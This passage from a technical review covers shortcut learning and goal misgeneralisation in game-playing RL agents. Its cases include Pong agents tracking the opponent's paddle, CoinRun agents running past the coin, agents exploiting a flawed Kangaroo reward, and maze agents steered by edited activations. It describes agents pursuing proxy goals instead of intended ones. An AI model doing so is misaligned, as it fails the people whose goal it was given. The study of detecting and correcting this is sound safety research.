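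Atrey and colleagues tried this on Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. Strong agents often dig a tunnel through the wall, and the ball then bounces around above it, scoring rapidly. Saliency maps highlight the tunnel, and many observers had inferred that agents learn to aim at tunnels. Atrey and colleagues mirrored the wall left to right, and in a further test mirrored the ball and paddle as well. The saliency pattern around the tunnel did not carry over, even though the tunnel was still there.

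This is evidence against the agent having a general concept of a tunnel that applies anywhere in the wall. It could still have learned to aim at a tunnel in the place where it usually dug one. The test also measured saliency, not where the agent sent the ball, so it is better evidence about the map's reliability than about the agent's play. Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to form hypotheses and experiments to decide between them.

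### Changing the opponent

An obvious experiment for Pong is to change how the opponent moves. Neuwirth and Riley (2021) did this in *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models*, while building an exhibit where visitors could play against a trained agent. They wrote their own version of Pong with two scripted opponents, one that always tracked the ball, like the Atari script, and one that tracked it only as it approached and otherwise moved at random.

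Agents trained against the constant tracker often reached 21 points after about 6,000 rounds. When the same agents faced the part-time tracker or a person, they did no better than random play. Training against the part-time tracker from the start did not solve the problem, since the agent never scored more than 15 points, even after 10,000 rounds.

Neuwirth and Riley suspected that the agents were using the opponent's paddle as an extra indicator of the ball's position. They thought making the ball easier to see might serve the same purpose, so they increased its diameter from 2 pixels to 6. The resulting agent outperformed all the others and could compete with a human. This suggests that networks adopt the shortcut partly because the ball is hard to see, although a larger ball is probably also easier to hit.

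### A policy built from named concepts

Delfosse and colleagues found the same shortcut in the original Atari game by building an agent whose decisions people can read. The agent, called a SCoBot (Successive Concept Bottleneck agent), chooses an action in three steps. First, a detector lists the objects on the screen with properties such as position, size and colour. Fixed functions then calculate relations between them, such as the vertical distance between two objects. Finally, an action selector chooses a move from these numbers alone. The researchers first train the selector as a small neural network with PPO, then distil it into a decision tree.

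The "bottleneck" is that the action selector receives information only as named quantities. In these experiments, the researchers read the objects from the game's memory instead of detecting them. The SCoBot averaged 17.2 points in Pong, slightly more than the 16.4 of a PPO agent that learned from pixels.

In the Pong position that Delfosse and colleagues examined, the tree's move depended mainly on the vertical distance between the two paddles and little on the ball. This led them to look more closely at the opponent's movements, and they found that these were correlated with the ball. They describe the problem as previously unknown, though Neuwirth and Riley had suspected it three years earlier.

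To test whether ordinary deep agents had the same weakness, they made the opponent invisible but let it play as usual. PPO agents that had beaten the visible opponent now scored about as badly as random agents, and so did the SCoBot. A DQN that had completely outplayed the visible opponent could no longer return the ball.

Saliency maps had not revealed this. In both the PPO and the DQN agents, they highlighted the ball and both paddles, as expected of an agent that tracks the ball and aims past its opponent. But the maps also fit an agent that uses the opponent's paddle to judge the ball's height. The opponent's paddle would be salient to such an agent, and the ball might be too, because the paddle doesn't show how far away the ball is.

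The researchers corrected the SCoBot simply by removing the opponent from its list of objects, so the policy could not depend on it. The new agent scored 17.5 in ordinary Pong and could also play against the invisible opponent. It doesn't need to see the opponent because steep shots are hard to return wherever the opponent is.

An extra reward for keeping the paddle level with the ball had a similar effect, and agents trained with it did not depend on the opponent's paddle. Delfosse and colleagues had introduced this reward to speed up learning, because an agent that moves at random takes about 2,230 steps on average to get its first reward. With the extra reward, a beginner made a winning shot about every 820 steps.

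Both corrections require someone to know in advance which objects matter. In Ms. Pac-Man, for example, removing the opponents would be disastrous because the player has to avoid ghosts. A network that learns from pixels also has no list of objects to edit.

Delfosse and colleagues compare the Pong agent to an agent in the game CoinRun that runs past the coin it should collect. However, the CoinRun agent remains competent while pursuing the wrong goal, whereas the Pong agent loses the ability to play.

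### Freezing the paddle

Hiding the opponent also changes the picture the network receives, which could disrupt an agent for reasons unrelated to the shortcut. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, tested agents on a subtler variant called LazyEnemy. The source code of Atari's games isn't public, so they altered the game by overwriting values in its memory as it ran. Their program reads the ball's horizontal speed from memory and, whenever the ball is heading towards the agent, resets the opponent's vertical position to its previous value. The opponent's paddle therefore stays visible but stops moving just when the agent has to work out where to go.

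Blüml and colleagues measure an agent's performance by how far it scores above random play:

change = ((M′ − R′) − (M − R)) / |M − R|

M and M′ are the agent's scores in the original game and the variant, and R and R′ are the scores from random play. A change of −100% means the agent does no better than random in the variant. In Pong, random play scores about −20.6 with either opponent. A DQN agent's score fell from 19 to −15, so it kept 5.6 of its 39.6 points above random, a change of −86%.

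| Player | Original Pong | LazyEnemy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| M-DQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| PPO with object masks | 18 | 12 | −16% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

M-DQN, i-DQN and C51 are later variants of DQN. "PPO with object masks" is a PPO agent that sees the objects without the background. That agent and IMPALA kept most of their performance, so the shortcut is common but not inevitable.

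It is unclear why IMPALA did so well. Blüml and colleagues suggest that its V-trace correction, more varied experience from many actors, or smoother updates may have helped. IMPALA also had a different network from the DQN agents, and the study didn't test these factors separately.

### Simpler games, lower scores

LazyEnemy is one of more than 224 variants of 33 games in HackAtari, the collection that Blüml and colleagues released with their study. They tested agents on 32 variants of 17 games. Most of these variants should make the game easier or change only its appearance. The six pixel-based algorithms were DQN, its three variations, PPO and IMPALA, as listed in the table. Each agent trained on 200 million frames of the original game, then played 30 episodes of each variant without further training.

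To check that the variants were easier, the researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games and one variant of each. A total of 160 people completed the study. The paper gives the final group as 128 after exclusions, but as 134 in one passage. Each participant practiced one game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and the variant for another 15.

People's scores rose sharply on 11 of the 15 games and clearly on two more. They fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variant added police cars that constantly chase the player, and more noticeably in Ms. Pac-Man, where the variant changed the maze. IMPALA lost more than half its performance on 10 of the 15 games, though its average across all the variants stayed above that of expert human players. The other pixel-based algorithms had larger losses.

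| Game and change | DQN | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: all cars stationary | 27 → 0 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| Kangaroo: no monkeys or coconuts | 9,669 → 19 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| Frostbite: ice blocks aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Breakout: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders: shields 3 pixels to the right | 4,173 → 475 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
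| Ms. Pac-Man: different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. The variant makes this trivial by stopping the traffic, but DQN never got the chicken across.

These comparisons measure how each player's score changes, not who plays better. The participants were beginners, and in the Breakout variant IMPALA still scored more than seven times as much as they did. Their 55% improvement in Pong was three points, with widely overlapping margins of error, and left them only slightly ahead of DQN. Some of the human gains may be due to practice, since the participants played the variant last, but practice is unlikely to explain fivefold increases like those in Kangaroo and Frostbite.

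Agents that receive information about objects instead of the full image generally lost less performance. Colour changes had little effect on them. SCoBots had the smallest overall loss of any agent, at 20% on a scale based on expert human scores, and they lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 games. Most gameplay changes still caused large drops in all the object-based agents. A list of objects removes irrelevant visual detail, but the agent can still rely on the wrong object, as the first SCoBot did in Pong.

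### Shortcut or poor adaptation?

A fall in score doesn't prove that an agent relied on a shortcut, because it may have learned a sensible rule and failed to adapt it to new conditions. Blüml and colleagues accept that this objection applies to earlier studies, which made games harder. They argue that their own variants are easier for people, so an agent that had learned the right skills should do at least as well as before.

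The reward can also explain some failures. In Kangaroo, the player is supposed to climb to the top of the screen to rescue a young kangaroo, but Delfosse and colleagues found that punching monkeys on the bottom floor earns more in total. Agents therefore tend to learn to punch monkeys, which the variant removes. Like the Crafter agent that walked into lava, such an agent is responding to a badly designed reward. SCoBots that received an extra reward for approaching the young kangaroo completed the level.

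The reply also doesn't rule out that agents fail because the variants are unfamiliar. People know from everyday life that a stationary car won't run them over, but a network that has only seen moving traffic may respond arbitrarily to a screen of stationary cars. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games to run on graphics processors. They note that trained agents can't simply switch between separately written versions of the same game. Even minor implementation details or different random numbers can disrupt them, although the task is the same and no misleading cue has been removed.

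The Pong shortcut is better supported than most of the other cases because researchers identified the cue and then manipulated it. LazyEnemy breaks the link between the paddle and the ball while leaving both on the screen, and removing the opponent from the SCoBot's input restored its play. Recording the deep agents' movements could strengthen the evidence further. If they follow the opponent's paddle, they should stop level with it when it freezes, whereas an agent that was merely confused would not be expected to stop there. When a HackAtari variant changes several things at once, a low score shows that the agent is fragile but not which cue it relied on.

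Finding the cue takes many targeted changes to the game, and HackAtari can alter only what a game keeps in memory. It can remove the monkeys in Kangaroo but not move the ladders. *JAXtari* lets researchers edit the game's rules, and a PPO agent can train on 100 million steps of pixel input in under an hour on one graphics processor. In its first tests, on 15 games, PPO agents usually did worse on the modified versions and rarely did better.

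## The CoinRun agent that runs past the coin

Unlike most of the Pong agents, some agents keep their skills when conditions change but use them for something their designers did not intend. The best-known example comes from CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the left end of a level and must reach a coin while avoiding enemies, buzzsaws and lava. Only the coin earns a reward, and collecting it ends the level. A program generates the levels at random, so an agent can't succeed by memorising a route, but the coin is always at the far right, next to a wall.

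An agent trained on these levels could learn to go either to the coin or to the right-hand end. Both rules earn the same reward in training, as with the lamp and the exit in the corridor.

### Moving the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) separated the two rules by moving the coin. They used PPO to train a memoryless version of the IMPALA network for 200 million steps on 100,000 ordinary levels. They then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere within reach. The agent still jumped over obstacles and dodged enemies to reach the end of the level, but it generally ignored the coin.

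This is called *goal misgeneralisation*, where an agent stays competent in a new setting but pursues something other than the intended goal. "Goal" here describes behaviour. The definition in *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) explicitly doesn't require the agent to represent a goal internally or want anything, so a heuristic such as "go right and avoid hazards" is enough. It does require that the agent could achieve the intended goal in the new setting, at least after a little extra training, because otherwise the failure is one of capability.

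Goal misgeneralisation also differs from problems caused by a badly designed reward, such as the Crafter agent walking into lava. The CoinRun agent received a correct reward in training but scores poorly on that same reward in the test.

Langosco and colleagues also propose a formal criterion for goal misgeneralisation. It compares two explanations of an agent's path, that the agent is pursuing some reward or that it is merely reacting to what is in front of it. The agent's goal has misgeneralised if the first explanation makes the path more probable and the agent still earns little of the intended reward. They checked the criterion on artificial paths in a small grid world. It gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path leading to the goal's old location was goal-directed, and 0.07 for a path that wandered randomly until it met a memorised route. The calculation is impractical for a game like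 CoinRun, so there they relied on the agent's visible behaviour.

The researchers measured two kinds of failure separately. In a capability failure, the agent dies or gets stuck before reaching either the coin or the end of the level. They measured these on the kind of levels used in training. In a goal failure, the agent misses the coin but reaches the end of the level. They measured these on levels with randomly placed coins. The two rates can't be added together because they come from different levels.

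They then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the training levels. Randomising just 2% of levels greatly reduced goal failures, and randomising more reduced them further. Even an agent that ignores coins will run into some, so for comparison they calculated how often an agent would miss an invisible coin. The agent trained without randomised levels missed the coin less often than this, so the coin may have slightly influenced it.

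Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different training algorithm and a network with memory. They trained ten copies of each agent and tested them on 1,000 episodes. Their standard agent earned almost the same reward whether the coin was visible or not, which suggests that it collected coins only by accident. Agents trained with coins spread over the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere.

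In the first remedy, the coin could be anywhere in a few of the training levels. In the second, it could be at 80%, 90% or 100% of the level's length, so it was often away from the end but never far from it. Both remedies included training levels that rewarded the agent for going to the coin and not for going to the end.

### Going right or going to the wall

An agent that runs to the end of the level could have learned either to go to the end wall or to go right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and ran through it every time, so the actor had learned to go right.

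The critic's estimate of future reward, by contrast, peaked when the agent was just left of the wall, where the coin would normally be, and was lower once the agent had passed through. In a separate test on 950 images from different stages of a level, the estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference.

The actor and the critic shared most of their network, and the critic's estimates had guided the actor's training. They could still learn different cues because no training experience distinguished between those cues. The wall was solid, so no agent ever got past it. An accurate account of what the critic values may therefore lead to a wrong prediction of what the agent will do.

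Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are easier to detect than the intended goal or that give more frequent guidance. Going right fits this description because the coin comes into view only near the end of a level, so an agent must go right for most of the level whatever its goal. The order in which an agent learns its tasks can also affect its goals, and in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) try to predict an agent's goals from that history.

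### Finding the objects a network responds to

Two years before the moved-coin paper, Jacob Hilton and colleagues examined the internals of a CoinRun agent. They gave it only five convolutional layers to make it easier to interpret. After about two billion steps of training with PPO, it failed about one level in 200. Because the coin is the only reward, the critic's estimate is roughly the probability that the agent will complete the level.

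They wanted to know which objects on the screen raised or lowered this estimate. They focused on the third convolutional layer, which has 32 channels. A channel is a grid of activations that responds to one kind of pattern wherever it appears on the screen. If a stands for the layer's activations and F for the part of the network that turns them into the value estimate, each activation's contribution is

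contribution = a × ∫₀¹ ∇F(αa) dα

They scaled all the layer's activations up from zero to their actual values in ten steps, measuring at each step how sensitive the estimate was to each activation. They then multiplied each activation's average sensitivity by its actual value to get its contribution. The contributions add up to the difference between the actual estimate and the estimate with the whole layer set to zero.

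This produces thousands of numbers for each screen. To summarise them, the researchers looked for a few combinations of channels that accounted for most of the contributions. They named each combination after what they saw in the parts of the screen that activated it most strongly. These features included coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left.

The features helped explain some of the agent's mistakes. In one failed level, the agent jumped towards a buzzsaw because a passing enemy had briefly hidden it and the agent had no memory. In another level, the estimated chance of success rose from 95% to 98% for a single step because the network mistook a yellow-brown background shape next to a wall for a coin.

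### Blinding the agent to a hazard

A feature's name is only a guess based on examples. To test two of the names, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights. Each feature corresponds to a direction v in the space of channel activations. They changed the next layer so that it ignored the part of its input that lay along v:

a → a − ((a·v)/(v·v)) v

If v carries information about buzzsaws, the edited agent should run into buzzsaws more often and otherwise play as before. They tested each version on 10,000 levels, and the table gives the percentage that ended in each kind of failure.

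| Version | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Other or several |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Blinded to buzzsaws | 12.76 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Blinded to enemies moving left | 0.36 | 4.69 | 0.97 | 0.07 |
| Original agent, invisible buzzsaws | 32.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Both edits had the intended effect and left the agent's other abilities largely intact. After the second edit, the agent also collided more often with enemies moving right, perhaps because enemies can change direction. The edits are stronger evidence than a saliency map, because the researchers predicted a specific change in behaviour and then produced it.

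In the last row, where buzzsaws were truly invisible, the agent hit them in 32.20% of levels, compared with 12.76% after the edit, so the network must have had other ways of detecting buzzsaws that the analysis had missed. Repeating the procedure never made the agent more than about half blind to buzzsaws without harming its other abilities.

### The diversity hypothesis

Hilton and colleagues found clear features mainly in the third layer, which detects objects. They noticed that CoinRun's levels also vary mainly in how objects are arranged, while the objects' appearance and the rules of the game hardly change. This led them to the *diversity hypothesis*: a network tends to develop interpretable features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, its training is varied enough at that level. They reason that a network can memorise details unless its training is varied enough to force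 it to learn features that work in general.

To test this, they trained two agents for each of seven numbers of training levels. Two researchers judged eight features per agent without being told how many levels it had trained on. The following figures are averages of their results.

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
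| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

An agent trained on only 100 levels seemed to have memorised how long each level took, using irrelevant background objects. The trend in the table is strong, but the judgments were subjective. In the first run with 100 training levels, one researcher rated 52.5% of the features as interpretable and the other rated 8.75%. The researchers could also sometimes guess how many levels an agent had seen, and they stopped rating once the trend seemed clear. They describe the hypothesis as highly unproven.

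One of their experiments also counts against a simple version of it. They tried to generate images that would strongly activate a chosen feature, which works well on networks trained to classify photographs, but they got only clouds of colour. Randomising the appearance of the game's objects during training did not help. They suspect that CoinRun requires so little visual skill that a network can get by on small patterns of pixels.

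Moving the coin also shows a limit of training on varied levels. Agents trained on 100,000 levels completed 99% of new levels and had mostly interpretable features, but the coin was at the far right in all of these levels. The varied layouts taught the agents to handle new layouts but gave them no reason to prefer the coin to the end of the level.

### Could the internal analysis have revealed the problem?

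The researchers who moved the coin also ran Hilton's published agent on their altered levels, and it ignored the coin as theirs had. Yet the earlier analysis had identified a coin feature and shown that this feature raised the estimated chance of success. A reader could easily have concluded from that analysis that the agent was trying to reach the coin.

Hilton and colleagues had noticed the ambiguity and pointed out in their paper that coins and long walls both appear at the end of every level. Suppose the estimate should rise by two percentage points when the end comes into view. The network could add one point for the coin and one for the wall, or add three for the coin and subtract one for the wall. Its estimates would be the same on every ordinary level, but the contributions would differ greatly. So a large contribution from the coin did not show how the network would respond to a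 coin on its own.

When the misgeneralisation researchers applied Hilton's tools to levels with moved coins, the coin generally no longer raised the estimate. The clear coin feature also disappeared. Coins turned up in several features, mixed with buzzsaws or patches of ground. They considered these results inconclusive, and Hilton's published reply explains why. He agreed that the agent was best described as trying to reach the end of the level, but raised several problems with the new analysis:

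- The altered levels came from a later version of CoinRun, which lacked the squares in the corner that showed the agent's speed. Moving the coin was therefore not the only change.
- The researchers had used the altered levels both to choose the features and to measure their contributions. The original coin feature might still have contributed a little, but too little to be selected.
- The most extreme examples can give a misleading impression of a feature. One feature appeared to detect buzzsaws but often responded to platforms with no buzzsaw nearby.

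Hilton also suggested that the coin's contribution might shrink because the early layers respond less to a coin in an unfamiliar place, or because the later layers give the coin feature less weight. He thought both were probably involved. In the first case the agent partly fails to detect the coin, and in the second it detects the coin but doesn't act on it. Running past the coin is compatible with either explanation. In ordinary levels the coin never appeared in the left half of the agent's view, so an agent that has just passed one receives input that never occurred in training.

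The internal analysis could therefore have raised the suspicion, but ordinary levels alone couldn't have settled it. The analysis also explained only the critic's estimates, and it was the actor that chose the moves. A more direct internal test would have been to blind the agent to coins, as the researchers had done with buzzsaws, and see whether it still finished its levels, but they reported no such test. Even if the agent had still finished, it might have had another way of detecting coins. Moving the coin was simpler and gave a clearer answer, but someone first had to suspect that its position mattered.

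### A misleading score

The score alone can also be misleading when the coins are moved. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on ordinary levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13% of them, which might suggest that it had partly learned the intended goal.

For comparison, a simple program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down and to the right collected the coin in 55.50% of levels, because many coins lie on or near the route to the end. The trained agent's advantage of 3.63 percentage points is too large to be chance with so many levels, but it may only reflect skill at avoiding hazards. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in plain view behind it.

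The random program dies more often than a trained agent, so a gap between them could come from better survival or from seeking coins. Making the coin invisible to the trained agent gives a better baseline because it keeps the agent's skill the same. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, point out that Langosco and colleagues never formally define what counts as a low reward, and that Shah and colleagues don't specify a reference value either.

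### Asking a person which goal was meant

Armstrong and colleagues developed a remedy called *concept extrapolation*, which looks for different goals that fit the same training experience. Their agent first learned from ordinary levels which situations earned a reward. It then explored 50 levels where the coin had been moved, recording the first 50 steps of each without receiving any reward. Their algorithm, ACE, compared the two sets of images and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin.

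A person then looked at a typical high-scoring image for each candidate and chose the one that showed the intended goal. The agent trained for another 100,000 steps on levels with moved coins, using the chosen function in place of a real reward. A "prudent" version skipped the human choice and optimized the average of the two candidates.

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Random moves to the right | 55.50% |
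| Standard agent | 59.13% |
| ACE, average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| ACE, with one human choice | 71.70% |

Unlike the standard agent, the last agent also turned back for coins it had passed. The extra training was only 0.05% as long as the standard agent's original 200 million steps. This suggests that the agent already had most of the skills needed to collect moved coins, as Shah and colleagues' definition requires.

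The agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. The comparison doesn't include an agent trained with real rewards for moved coins, so it is unclear how much better any agent could have done. ACE also trained on images from the new levels, whereas the standard agent did not. The algorithm is proprietary, so other researchers can't check how it found the two candidates. Armstrong and colleagues tested it only on CoinRun, where its success depended on the intended goal being one of those two. In a more complex task, many goals could fit the training data, and a person might not be able to tell them apart from a picture.

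### Training on the levels where the agent does worst

Another approach changes which levels the agent trains on. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) observe that ordinary training maximises the average return, which hardly changes if an agent fails only on rare levels. If the coin is away from the end in 1% of CoinRun levels, and an agent that always runs right misses it in half of those, the agent loses only 0.5% of the available reward, about as much as Hilton's agent lost through ordinary accidents.

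Their first theorem formalizes this, assuming that returns lie between 0 and 1 and that training may end with any policy whose average return is within ε of the best possible. If the share of levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy is at most ε, training can end with a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere. The theorem does not show that this outcome is likely.

The alternative is to minimise *regret*, the difference between the best achievable return on a level and the return the agent gets. An adversary chooses the levels with the highest regret, and the agent trains on those. If the agent runs past misplaced coins, the adversary keeps choosing levels that have them. The second theorem states that a policy within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any mix of the available levels. Such a policy can't fail badly on rare levels,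 because the adversary would choose those levels.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this in three simplified mazes rather than in CoinRun. The mazes were modelled on other environments from the moved-coin study, including ones where a mouse looks for cheese. In two of the mazes, ordinary training led to the wrong goal unless about 10% of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1% was enough. The share needed therefore varies between environments, and the 2% that worked in CoinRun was the smallest share above zero that Langosco and colleagues tried.

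The regret-based methods generally needed fewer such levels. In the maze where the cheese was usually in the top left corner, all of them learned the right goal when the cheese was elsewhere in 1% of levels, and some needed even fewer. The best method edited existing levels to create similar ones and calculated the exact best return for each. It was robust in all three mazes even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the goals.

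In a complex game nobody can calculate the best possible return exactly, so the more realistic methods estimated it as the highest return the agent had achieved on a level. In the third type of maze, where the mouse collects keys to open chests, the agent rarely did well by chance on the levels that mattered. The estimates of the best return were therefore too low on those levels, and the adversary's regret estimates were low too. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

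Abdel Sadek and colleagues also assume that the reward is reliable on the distinguishing levels and that the adversary has access to such levels. CoinRun's standard generator always puts the coin at the far right, so an adversary that could only select from its levels would never find one with the coin elsewhere. In the cheese mazes, an agent trained with the level-editing method could learn the right goal without any distinguishing levels at the start, but only if the edits could create them. In CoinRun, the editor would need to be able to move the coin.

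## Maze agents with several competing goals

Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on a maze game where the target's position, unlike that of the coin in CoinRun, varied a little during training. A mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of a maze and earns a reward for reaching a piece of cheese. The researchers trained 15 networks that differed only in where the cheese could be. The cheese was always in the top-right square for the first network, somewhere in the top-right 2 by 2 block for the second, and so on up to a 15 by 15 block. The largest mazes measure 25 by 25 squares.

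*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) studies the fifth of these networks, which has 15 convolutional layers and 3.5 million parameters. During training, heading for the corner always brought the mouse near the cheese, but the mouse still had to find the cheese to earn the reward. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the mouse sometimes goes to it and sometimes passes it on the way to the corner. In a few mazes it reaches neither. This is a less clear-cut case of goal misgeneralisation than CoinRun, because the network has learned to respond to both the cheese and the corner.

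### Predicting which way the mouse will go

The mazes have no loops, so only one direct route connects any two squares. In many mazes, the routes to the cheese and to the corner start out together and then split at a square that Mini and colleagues call the *decision square*. They ran the network on 10,000 random mazes and kept the 5,239 that had a decision square and had the cheese outside the top-right 5 by 5 block. They then predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese using logistic regression, which finds the weighted sum of chosen features that best predicts a yes-or-no outcome.

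Three of the eleven features tested gave stable results: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and both the straight-line distance and the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese. The mouse was less likely to reach the cheese when any of these was larger. The table shows prediction accuracy on mazes not used for fitting.

| Basis for the prediction | Accuracy |
|---|---|
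| Always guess "cheese" | 71.4% |
| All three distances | 82.4% |
| Without the distance from cheese to corner | 75.9% |
| Without the number of steps to the cheese | 81.9% |
| Without the straight-line distance to the cheese | 81.7% |

Predicting from the three distances produces over a third fewer errors than always guessing "cheese". Some of the remaining errors are unavoidable because the network outputs probabilities, so the mouse can act differently in two runs of the same maze.

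It is odd that straight-line distance matters, because the mouse can't walk through walls and discounting depends only on the number of steps. An agent that weighed discounted rewards would treat cheese ten steps away the same whether it lay at the end of a straight corridor or just behind a wall. Mini and colleagues conclude that seeing cheese nearby helps trigger the pursuit of it. This would be a heuristic, since cheese that looked close in training was usually only a few steps away.

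The evidence for an effect of straight-line distance is weaker than for path length, and the researchers are more cautious about it. The two distances to the cheese are strongly correlated, which makes their influence hard to separate, and dropping either one from the regression barely reduces its accuracy. For path length, the researchers also lengthened the route to the cheese in one example while keeping the straight-line distances the same, and the mouse became far less likely to go for the cheese. When they repeated the regression on 13 of the networks, with about 550 mazes for each, a longer path made reaching the cheese less likely in all 13. A longer straight-line distance did so in nine, had no effect in three, and had the opposite effect in one.

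The distance from the cheese to the corner is the most useful of the three features. In training, the rewarded cheese was always near the corner, so the network seems to respond more strongly to cheese in situations that resemble those. Mini and colleagues interpret this as several goals whose strength depends on the context. The regression alone can't establish that, because a network following a single rule that weighed the distances would be just as predictable. The narrow range of training positions also affects how often the network finds the cheese. The network trained with cheese anywhere in the 15 by 15 block finds it far more often, though it still occasionally ends up somewhere else.

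### Eleven channels that track the cheese

To find out how the network represents the cheese, Mini and colleagues looked at a layer about halfway through the network. This layer has 128 channels, each a 16 by 16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to the layout of the screen. When the researchers moved the cheese around a maze, a patch of positive activations moved with it in 11 of the channels.

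A channel that follows the cheese might also carry other information, for example about nearby walls. The researchers tested this by *resampling*: they ran the network on one maze but replaced the activations of the 11 channels with those from a second maze. If the channels carry only the position of the cheese, this should make no difference when the cheese is in the same place in both mazes. When the positions differ, the mouse should act as if the cheese were where it is in the second maze.

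Across 200 mazes, swapping in the channels' activations from a maze with the cheese elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40% of cases, compared with 11% when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes. The channels therefore influence the mouse mainly through the position of the cheese, but not exclusively, since the second figure would otherwise be close to zero.

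Another test on 30 mazes measured the average change in action probabilities over all squares, most of which are far from any difficult choice.

| Channels replaced | Cheese in the same place | Cheese in a random place |
|---|---|---|
| 11 cheese-tracking channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels, chosen at random | 0.60% | 0.54% |

The position of the cheese made a difference only for the cheese-tracking channels, as expected. But replacing these channels disturbed the mouse's behaviour more than replacing random ones did, even when the cheese was in the same place. Mini and colleagues acknowledge that the result would be stronger if the channels carried only the position of the cheese. They suggest that they may have picked channels with an unusually large influence on behaviour in general.

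### Steering the mouse with one activation

If these channels guide the mouse, editing them should redirect it. Mini and colleagues edited one of them, channel 55, by setting a single activation to +5.5 at the grid position matching a chosen part of the maze. They left the layer's other 32,767 activations unchanged. The mouse often went there and ignored the real cheese. The edit worked best for places near the route to the top-right corner and often failed elsewhere, much as the unedited network often ignores cheese far from the corner.

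To measure how well this works, they used the probability that the mouse takes the direct route to a target. Long routes have low probabilities simply because they involve more moves, so the researchers took the geometric mean over the n moves of the route:

P = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Here p₁ is the probability that the policy makes the correct first move, p₂ the probability that it makes the correct second move, and so on. The researchers removed the cheese from each maze and made every open square the target in turn. In 13-by-13 mazes, P averaged 0.647 when they edited channel 55 and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels with a smaller value of +1.0 in each.

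Even with these averages, the mouse would rarely follow a long route without a mistake, because the probabilities multiply with each move. If every move had a probability of 0.647, it would follow a ten-step route perfectly only 1.3% of the time, rising to 2.6% at 0.695. The mouse can still reach the target after a wrong turn, so it arrives more often than this, but the edits give only partial control.

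Putting real cheese on the target square attracted the mouse more strongly than any of the edits. Mini and colleagues take this as evidence that the network has other ways of tracking cheese that they didn't find. That is plausible, since Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun agent could still avoid many buzzsaws after they removed the feature they knew about. But the comparison also reflects how crude the edits are. Real cheese may change several neighbouring activations in each channel, by amounts the later layers were trained on, whereas the edit changes one activation per channel to a value chosen by trial and error. Copying the 11 channels' activations from a maze with cheese on the target square, and measuring P again, would show how much of the gap is due to other channels.

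### Adding and subtracting steering vectors

The researchers also edited the whole layer at once, without choosing channels by hand. They ran the network on two pictures of the same maze, one with cheese and one without, with the mouse at its starting square in both. Subtracting the second set of activations from the first gave a list of 32,768 differences, which they called the *cheese vector*. This is an example of a *steering vector*, a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour:

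new activations = original activations + α × steering vector

Setting α = −1 subtracts the cheese vector from the activations. At the starting square, this is by definition the same as hiding the cheese. The researchers also subtracted the same vector at every other square, where the picture and activations differ from those at the start, so the method was not guaranteed to work there. In a test on 100 mazes, the subtraction greatly reduced the agent's probability of turning towards the cheese at the decision square.

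In many mazes, subtracting the vector had the same effect as removing the cheese from the picture, though in a few it did not. A cheese vector from one maze also worked in another if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. Both findings suggest that subtracting the vector mostly stops the network from detecting cheese in a particular place. This could also explain why adding the vector had no effect, since the network already detects the cheese and a stronger signal gives it no new information.

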